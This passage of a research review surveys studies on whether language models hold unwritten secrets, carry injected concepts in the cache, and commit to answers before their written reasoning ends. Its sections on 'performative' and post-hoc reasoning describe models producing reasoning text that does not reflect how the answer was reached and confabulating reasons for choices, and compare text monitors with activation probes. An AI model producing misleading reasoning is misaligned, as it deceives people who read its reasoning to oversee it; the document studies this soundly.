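*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. In hangman, the host chooses a secret word $s$, and the rules determine the correct reply $\mathcal{R}(s, H, x)$ to a guess $x$ after the public conversation $H$. A model that receives only the public conversation draws its reply from a distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid H, x)$, which doesn't depend on $s$.

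Suppose the board shows three blanks followed by "net", and the word could still be "planet" or "magnet". If the player guesses "g", the host must say no for "planet" and fill in the third letter for "magnet". The model has the same reply distribution in both cases, so it can't give the right reply with certainty in both. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such a model can't leave more than one word possible and also stay consistent with a single word.

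The conclusion is slightly too strong. A model that played "planet" in every game would satisfy both of the paper's definitions, because it would always give the correct replies and a player who didn't know this would still think that several words were possible. The proof does exclude consistency with *every* word the host might have chosen, and so with a choice that varies between games with the same public text. The exception is plausible, since GPT-OSS 120B, one of the tested models, revealed "planet" more often than any other word.

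Their experiment avoids the weakness of the yes-counts because it compares several continuations of the same game. A program guesses letters for four turns, and then the conversation splits into branches. In one branch, the program asks the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, it asks whether the word is a particular candidate. The five candidates all fit the board and include the revealed word. The model passes if it confirms the revealed word and rejects the other four, provided it hasn't given the word away earlier.

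Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games with each of four open models at a temperature of 0.3, deleting any hidden reasoning after each turn. The models passed 2% to 12% of the games. GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected every candidate, including the word it gave in the other branch, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several. They varied the split point only for GPT-OSS 120B, and splitting the conversation after two, six or eight turns made little difference.

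They also had the models play patients with a secret illness, as in an exercise for medical students. Without private memory, three of the models again scored low, but GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of the time, and 50% with Mem0, which retrieves notes on the public conversation. Those notes could not contain an illness the model had never mentioned. GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured sarcoidosis, and choosing it again in every branch might explain part of its score.

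### Secrets that seem to drift

If a model has not chosen a number, asking for it repeatedly can make the number seem to change. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo and colleagues (2026) played a guessing game and branched the conversation at different turns to ask for the secret. According to Shkolnikov, they treated the answers as measurements of the model's internal belief and concluded that this belief drifts. He objects that each question is new text that produces a new state, so the answers can change even if no earlier belief did.

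He tested this on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with a list of ten numbered options. In the basic condition, he prompted the model to choose one secretly, and a script supplied the reply "DONE". In the comparison condition, the system prompt also stated that the secret choice was option 8. He measured the probabilities of all ten answers directly instead of estimating them from samples.

| What the text contained | Later answers |
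|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly | Spread over the ten options |
| A stated secret choice | About 99.9% of the probability on that option |
| A choice that the program had sampled and added to the text | Followed that choice in about 99% of branches |

When the text stated no choice, the models' answers changed across repeated questions, much like the drift Luo and colleagues reported. Stating a choice in the text almost eliminated the drift. Both models also gave the number belonging to the stated option in all 160 cases, so they were not just repeating its label.

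These controls rule out a simpler explanation, that the models can't keep track of a secret or won't reveal one when asked. They don't completely rule out that the state after "DONE" held a constant number that the later question failed to retrieve, since a number written in the prompt is presumably easier to retrieve than one that exists only in activations. But the experiment gives no evidence that such a number existed.

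Some of the drift in this game would be reasonable even for a careful player without a secret. Between the first and last questions about the choice, the script answered five questions about the secret, and together those answers ruled out every option except 8. A model that moved from 3 to 8 would be adjusting to the text, so answering 8 at the end doesn't show that the model chose it at the start.

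Shkolnikov also asked the models for reasons. Once an option was in the text, the models explained it, even when the program had drawn it at random. When the system prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, they gave that reason. A plausible explanation of a choice is therefore no better evidence that the model had decided earlier than the choice itself is.

### Planting a concept in the cache

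The cache can still carry unwritten content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) deliberately put such content there and asked the model about it. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, and made steering vectors for nine concepts, including cats, bread, fear and truth, with a neutral prompt as the comparison.

The experimenters added one of these vectors in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message and a scripted reply, then removed it. The unmodified model then processed a second message, which asked whether it detected an injected thought, and a scripted opening to its answer, "The answer is". The experimenters recorded the probability that the next token would be "yes". The text was the same with and without the injection, and the model generated none of it, so any difference in this probability had to come through the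 cache entries for the first message and reply.

Averaged over the nine concepts, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the model was asked a bare question. When the first message also explained how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog version of the experiment by Pearson-Vogel (writing as vgel), gives separate results for two of the concepts. With the explanation, the probability of "yes" was 53% for "cat" and 20% for "bread". With filler text of the same length instead, it was only 4% for "cat", so the longer prompt alone doesn't account for the increase.

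To check whether an injection just makes the model more inclined to say "yes", Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked unrelated questions. Answers to plain factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on answers to the question about injection. But answers to questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they moved more than answers to the question about injection. Part of the effect could be a general disturbance that appears where the model is unsure.

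There is better evidence that the cache carried the particular concept. The experimenters gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in shuffled order, asked for the number of the injected one, and read the answer from the late layers with the logit lens. The mutual information between injected and predicted concepts was 1.05 bits with the explanation and 1.66 with the best prompt, out of a maximum of 3.17. With the best prompt, the answer was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Since the correct number changed with each shuffle, a tendency to produce words related to the concept could not have produced these results.

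Other researchers dispute whether this amounts to introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald's argument that such readings show only that an injection's effects persist, and accept this limit. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who found that models can't reliably tell an edit to their activations from a matched change to their input. Neither objection matters much to whether unwritten content can persist in the cache, since that doesn't require introspection.

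The size and origin of the planted content matter more. The experimenters added a strong vector at every token of a long message, across a third of the layers, and nobody has shown that a model asked to think of a number leaves a comparable trace. The prompt also had large and inconsistent effects. The explanation that improved detection in Qwen reduced accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. So if a model fails to report planted content under one prompt, that is weak evidence that the cache lacks it.

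### Disowning a word that someone else wrote

Some chat systems let users write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used prefilling to test whether Claude models consult their earlier states without being asked about them. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said that it was an accident.

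Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the activations before the prefilled word. The model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the same vector later, while the model processed the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey compared these conditions on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in how often they disowned the word.

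A model could judge the prefilled word by working out again from the text what it would have written, or by reading a representation of its intended reply from the cache. Lindsey takes the result as a sign that the model refers to its earlier activations, but notes that there are many possibilities between these two. The control with the later injection supports his interpretation, because it shows that the position of the vector matters.

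But the injection also changes the information the model would use to make a fresh estimate. If the cache entries for the sentence now contain something about bread, "bread" becomes a more likely reply to that sentence, and the model could accept it without reading any stored intention. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to guard against the vector having overwritten it. But a model may copy the words correctly and still treat the sentence as being about bread.

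In another experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' activations on the copied sentence moved towards the vector for that word, but less so when they were told not to think about it. This shows directly that a model can represent a word throughout a passage that never mentions it. However, the prompt named the word, so the model could also retrieve it from there at a later step, whereas in the number game no earlier text contains the answer.

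### Whether models are "stateless"

These results bear on an ongoing argument on internet forums. People who call language models stateless often compare them to someone who wakes up with no memory of yesterday and has only a transcript to go by. The transcript records that this person thought of a number, but not which number.

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, rejects the comparison. vgel summarises the argument in the explanation used as the prompt for the injection experiment. Information moves up through the layers in the residual stream and across positions through keys and values. A route that climbs $n$ layers and crosses $m$ positions can take its steps in $\binom{m+n}{n}$ orders, or 35 for four layers and three positions. Later positions therefore have many ways to receive what earlier positions computed, and Janus concludes that it is wrong to say that a model can't,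 in principle, introspect on its past states.

In a forum post about the injection results, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues write that "Transformers are stateful within a conversation!" They concede that a provider can discard the cache and recompute it, but say this makes no difference from the model's point of view. One commenter, who had tried to replicate Anthropic's work, replied that detecting an injected concept is the easier part. The commenter argued that almost any concept can be told apart from others in vectors with thousands of entries, and that what varies is how training leads the model to act on it.

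Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "stateless". A model isn't stateless in the sense that later steps receive only the words, because those steps read keys and values, which can contain conclusions the text doesn't state. But anyone with the text and the model's weights can rebuild the cache, so an ordinary conversation is stateless in the sense that it has no information beyond those two. The number of routes doesn't change this, since they all start from the same text.

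The injection experiment is an exception to the second meaning, and vgel and colleagues' concession doesn't fully apply to it. If a provider deleted the edited cache and recomputed it from the text, the planted concept would be gone and the model would answer "no" again. The experiment shows that the cache can hold a concept from outside the text, but an unedited conversation has no such outside source.

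The transcript comparison also fails in one respect, because a model that reprocesses its transcript recovers everything it had computed, while a person who wakes up without memories can't reconstruct yesterday's thoughts from a transcript. In the number game, reprocessing still doesn't produce a number that varies between runs, because the model never computed one.

### Numbers written in hidden reasoning

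A reasoning model can avoid this problem by writing "I'll take 4" in the reasoning that the user doesn't see. The number is then part of the text, so runs that choose different numbers have different text, and the identical-state argument no longer applies. This works only while the program keeps the reasoning.

In late 2025, standard chat interfaces often discarded a model's reasoning between turns. Baldelli and colleagues cite documentation of this from OpenAI and Hugging Face. They also played hangman in the public chat interfaces on November 25, 2025. In the first turn, Gemini 3's displayed summary of its reasoning gave the secret word as "GALAXY". When the player asked about the letter A, the summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A. This is a single conversation, but it is what we would expect if the first turn's reasoning had been deleted.

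The main experiment compared models whose reasoning was discarded with models that kept all of it. In a third version, a separate step after every turn updated a short private note, which the program put back into the prompt. The figures are the percentages of games in which the model's answers agreed with its secret.

| Model | Game | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept | Private note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
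| GPT-OSS 20B | Hangman | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Hangman | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen3-32B | Hangman | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen3-235B | Hangman | 12 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Illness | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Illness | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3-32B | Illness | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | Illness | 14 | 82 | 56 |

The weights were the same across each row, so the large gains in hangman came from keeping the secret in text that the model could read. The note was usually shorter than 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. Qwen3-32B gained little in the illness game. Without private memory, it often failed there by naming the illness openly, which a better memory doesn't prevent.

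Providers can change how they handle old reasoning, and the same model may behave differently in a chat window and through a programming interface, so it is worth checking the exact set-up before interpreting any game of this kind. One test is to ask the model to write a random five-digit number in its reasoning but leave it out of its reply, then split the conversation into 20 branches and ask for the number in each. If the branches agree within one game, and the number differs between games even when the visible replies are the same, the reasoning is still in the model's context. If the branches disagree, either the number is no longer in the context or the model never wrote one down.

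How the program deletes the reasoning can also affect whether information about the number remains. If the program rebuilds the cache from the shortened text, the only information left is what the visible reply reveals. If it removes only the reasoning's entries, the reply's entries stay in the cache. The model computed those while it could still read the number, so they may carry some information about it, as later entries did for the dropped facts in Cai and Cai's experiment.

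## Dating a commitment during written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may favour its eventual answer long before it writes that answer. An experimenter can date this preference by measuring it at many points in the text and looking for the point after which it no longer changes. The date depends on the threshold used, the wording of the possible answers and the method of measurement.

### Onset, commitment time and lead

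Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give exact definitions for questions with two possible answers. They start with the score of an answer phrase $y$, such as "Verdict: yes", at a given point in the text. If $\xi$ is the model's state at that point, the score is

$$S(y \mid \xi) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid \xi,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This is the log-probability that the model would write the whole phrase next. If an answer has several wordings, the experimenter adds up their probabilities and takes the logarithm of the total. The log-odds of yes against no are then

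$$\delta = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi)$$

If these are the only two answers allowed, the probability of yes is $1/(1+e^{-\delta})$. A $\delta$ of 2 nats gives 0.881, or odds of about 7.4 to one.

When both phrases begin with "Verdict:", the scores for that shared opening cancel in the subtraction. $\delta$ is then the margin between "yes" and "no" that the model would have if "Verdict:" were already written. It can therefore measure the preference at points where the model was about to write something else.

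The answer onset is the first token at which a simple parser can read the answer from the text. The commitment time is the first token before onset at which $\delta$ favours the eventual answer by at least a threshold $\gamma$, provided the favoured answer doesn't change again before onset. The lead is the number of tokens between the two.

Suppose we ask a model whether 2 + 3 + 1 + 3 is even, and it writes "Total is 9, so odd. Verdict: no". The values below are invented. Each word, digit and punctuation mark counts as one token.

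| Position | Token | $\delta$ after this token | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total | +2.4 | yes |
| 2 | is | +0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | −1.3 | no |
| 4 | , | −2.5 | no |
| 5 | so | −1.6 | no |
| 6 | odd | −6.0 | no |
| 7 | . | −6.3 | no |
| 8 | Verdict | −7.0 | no |
| 9 | : | −7.4 | no |
| 10 | no | | (onset) |

With a threshold of 2, the first token doesn't count because the margin favours the wrong side. At the third token, "no" moves ahead, but by too little. The fourth token meets both conditions, so the commitment time is 4 and the lead is 6 tokens. The margin drops to 1.6 at the fifth token, which Zhang and colleagues' definition allows because "no" is still ahead. If the margin had to stay above the threshold, as in the earlier example about Canberra, the commitment time would be 6 and the lead 4.

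### Why rerunning a greedy continuation proves nothing

If a model wrote its reasoning with greedy decoding, cutting the text after each token and letting the model finish it greedily cannot show when the model committed to its answer. The same weights and text give the same state, so greedy decoding picks the same tokens again until the answer appears. Every cut therefore leads to the eventual answer, and taking the first one that does would always place the commitment at the first token.

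In the example, a rerun from "Total" ends in "no", although the model favours "yes" at that point by 11 to 1. The rerun shows only that the answer was determined, which is true of every reply decoded greedily with exact arithmetic. Sampling many continuations from the same point tests something different, because they can end in different answers.

### Results on Qwen3-4B

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 352 arithmetic questions and had it fill in a five-line template that ended with the verdict. Three sets of questions asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, and the fourth asked which of two sums was larger. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with more tightly controlled templates.

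| Questions | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead | Mean lead in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same, reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same, "affirmative" or "negative" as the answer | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

In the first three sets, the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, so a minority of long leads raised the means. The short leads are also less impressive because the original even-or-odd template made the model write "even" or "odd" on the line just before the verdict. The parser ignores that line, but a human reader would already know the answer from it. If the repeat kept this line, a lead of about four tokens starts only slightly before the word "odd".

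The model got ten of the 64 comparisons wrong. In eight of those ten, it had committed to the wrong answer early, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens, so an early commitment does not indicate that the answer is right.

A large margin early in the reply often did not predict the eventual answer. In the even-or-odd sets, the favoured answer changed between 2.4 and 6.6 times per reply on average. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped once the margin reached 2 and the last three available values favoured the same answer. It usually stopped almost immediately, and the favoured answer matched the eventual one in only 51% to 52% of the even-or-odd replies, about the same as guessing. Rules tuned on part of the data were right 90% to 100% of the time on the rest, but most of them stopped only once the reply was at least 65% complete.

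A linear reader could recover $\delta$ from the state at layer 21, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 in the three even-or-odd sets. When the researchers trained the reader on other sets and tested it on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell to 0.44. The correlation was high again when the training data included all three sets, so the state contained the information under each prompt, but along different directions.

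Steering had little effect. At the highest strength tested, adding a direction that predicts $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer 24 moved $\delta$ by an average of 0.115 nats, while the average margin was about 2.58. The favoured answer changed in 1.6% of states, and none of the written answers changed. The direction encoded the preference, but this experiment doesn't show that the model used that direction.

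The main results come from one small model, short templates and greedy decoding. Leads were also positive in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, though in some cases only with a more lenient parser. The favoured answer also depends on which answer phrases are scored. When Zhang and colleagues scored the bare answer words instead of the full answer line, it differed in 11% of states for the reworded prompt.

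### Three other methods

Long reasoning and open-ended answers usually call for other methods, each of which measures something slightly different.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing an early answer | The answer the model gives if its reasoning stops here | Later changes of answer, and shifts in probability that leave the top answer the same |
| Probing before or during the reasoning | Whether the eventual answer can be read from the activations | Information the probe can't read, and whether the model uses what the probe finds |
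| Resampling many continuations | How often the model goes on to reach each answer | Whether the model has computed the answer yet |

To force an answer, the experimenter cuts the reasoning off after a sentence, closes it, and adds the start of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model may then continue calculating instead of answering. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) guards against this in arithmetic problems by allowing only 16 tokens for an early answer and excluding continuations that resume the reasoning. It also distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer at a certain point from whether the answer stays correct at every later point.

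Probes need the usual controls against learning the task themselves. A probe that predicts whether the final answer will be correct doesn't show when the model committed to an answer, because a model can commit to a wrong one. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), probes of this kind became more accurate towards the end of the reasoning.

Resampling comes closest to what the model would do, but it can make an answer look settled before the model has computed it. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and reaches 408 in all 100 runs sampled from the prompt. If forced to answer immediately after the prompt, it may still be wrong, because it hasn't done the multiplication. A forced answer can also be right when many continuations from the same point end in a different answer.

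Resampling can also measure how much a single sentence matters. *Thought Branches* (2025) cuts the text before sentence $S$ and samples replacements $T$. It keeps the replacements that differ from $S$ in meaning, then compares the final answers that follow with those reached when $S$ stays in place:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\big)$$

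A low score doesn't prove that the idea in $S$ is irrelevant, because reasoning models often write the same idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* therefore adds a second measure for cases where the idea is absent from the whole text. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applied resampling to two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and found that sentences stating a plan or expressing uncertainty had more influence than sentences doing a calculation or recalling a fact.

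The main drawback is cost. Fifty continuations from each of 200 sentences make 10,000 partial replies for a single question.

### Performative reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "performative" when it continues after the model has become confident of its answer but doesn't reveal that confidence. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

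At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. They forced the model to answer immediately, trained probes on its activations, and had another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning so far and report any answer the text indicated. Linear probes on a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used probes that combine the activations of all the tokens so far.

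On MMLU-Redux, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

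This measure compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. The monitor had instructions to give no answer unless the text indicated one, which stopped it from solving the question itself. The gap therefore shows that the text had not yet stated the answer, but not necessarily that the text would mislead a reader.

DeepSeek-R1's probe started above 90% confidence and stayed there in 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux replies. Backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these replies and 4.5% in the others. In one of the less confident replies, the question was about Python 3, but the probe predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The researchers looked for shifts in the probe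 within ten steps of such remarks, but the pattern varied with the model, the test and the settings.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five smaller models at the last token before the reasoning began. On three of their four yes-or-no tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 in nearly every case. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing.) On the fourth task, logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUC was 0.69 to 0.88.

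They also replaced the reasoning in correct replies with either an ellipsis or an argument for the wrong answer. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The wrong argument changed more than half of every model's answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. Reasoning also helped least on this task, so a model can have an answer before it reasons and still give a different one after reading a bad argument.

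Cox and colleagues then steered along the probe's direction, which often reversed the answer, more often than random vectors of the same size did. They take this as evidence that the early state causes the answer. But they added the steering vector at every token after the prompt, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the state before the reasoning. In a reasoning model, steering rarely reversed the answer.

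### Late and reversible answers on hard problems

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded when the answer last changed. On average across all their tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

Those averages hide large differences between tasks. Qwen3-4B changed its choice of software tool in about 1% of cases, but it changed its answer to 76.5% of the mathematics problems. These percentages ignore brief changes, because Datta and colleagues smoothed the results and counted a new answer only after it had held for several sentences. Smoothing matters most on hard problems, as these results from three more difficult tests show:

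| Test | Accuracy | Answer changes per reply | Tokens after the last change | Same, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 5.2% | 10.8 | 49.9% | 67.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 10.9 | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 72.7% | 14.3 | 16.4% | 32.9% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that early decisions persist on hard problems, with 32% to 67% of the reasoning coming after the last change in the smoothed answer. On AIME, the unsmoothed answer kept changing until only about a sixth of the reasoning was left. Some of those late changes are probably noise, but smoothing would also remove real changes that lasted only a few sentences, so both figures are worth reporting. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers settled halfway through and were nearly always wrong, so a settled answer there may mean only that the model had stopped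 making progress.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also forced an answer after every sentence, but they dated commitment to the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In GPT-OSS 20B, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the test, compared with 13% to 23% in Gemma 4 26B. The timing depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task.

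The analysis included only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning and on which reasoning raised its confidence substantially. It therefore excluded the easy questions on which reasoning looks most performative. Many of the remaining replies included a confident wrong guess before the jump. On one mathematics test, replies with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer.

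### Decorative or working text

The argument that the later text is decorative is strongest on easy questions. If a probe can read the answer before the reasoning begins, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis leaves the answer unchanged, the model can hardly have reached the answer through the text. The text can also justify an answer the model reached some other way. Under steering, one of Cox and colleagues' models wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the answer that this claim supported. Such reasoning would mislead someone reading it to learn why the model gave its answer.

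Scalena and colleagues extend the argument to harder problems. They changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on AIME 2025 and forced the model to answer again. The table shows how often it still gave its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Before the commitment | After the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the text after commitment has little or no influence on the answer. But the comparison was uneven, because the model could still read the intact reasoning behind its answer when they changed the later numbers, but had no intact copy of the earlier numbers when they changed those. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. Some of the changed numbers may have been the stated answer itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given a finished chain of reasoning tend to copy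 the answer stated in it instead of following the steps again, so corrupting a stated answer could change the output even if the other steps had no effect.

The definition also has a problem. Commitment dates come from completed replies, and any correction moves the date later, so the text after the commitment can't have changed the answer. The amount of that text is a real finding, but the definition guarantees that the text leaves the answer unchanged, much as greedy decoding guarantees the result of a rerun.

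A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, as when someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total. To find out whether later reasoning works as a check, an experimenter has to stop the model at a point chosen without knowing how the reply will end, and measure how many fewer answers are correct.

Several of these studies used probes to decide when to stop the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy while skipping 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond. But when Scalena and colleagues stopped GPT-OSS 20B early on a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and they saved only 6% of the tokens. Their probe sometimes stopped the model before it had committed, which probably explains part of the loss. Much of the later text can therefore be cut safely, at least on some tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance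 which part.

A model often works out its answer in the reasoning it writes before committing to one. The last layer's output reaches later steps only through the chosen token, so writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it from the first layer of the next step. *The Last Word Often Wins* tested this by stopping two Qwen2.5 models after each step of school mathematics problems. The answer was available less than 5% of the time early on and became available gradually as the steps accumulated. When Datta and colleagues removed all the reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 15 points on multiple-choice questions and by 60 on mathematics.

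Reasoning can also make an answer worse. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines image questions that a model answered wrongly after reasoning. Before the reasoning began, the correct option was slightly ahead. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option had overtaken it, and it stayed ahead at the later checkpoints.

If performative text doesn't help a model reach its answer, training the model to write less of it should not reduce accuracy. *Drop the Act* (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning filtered by a probe. On school mathematics, the reasoning became 19% shorter and accuracy rose by 5.2 points, though almost none of the reasoning had been performative before training. On programming problems, the measured rate of performative reasoning fell from 0.267 to 0.076. The final model solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems, compared with 21.4% for the baseline, but this difference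 of about four problems is too small to show whether training removed useful reasoning.
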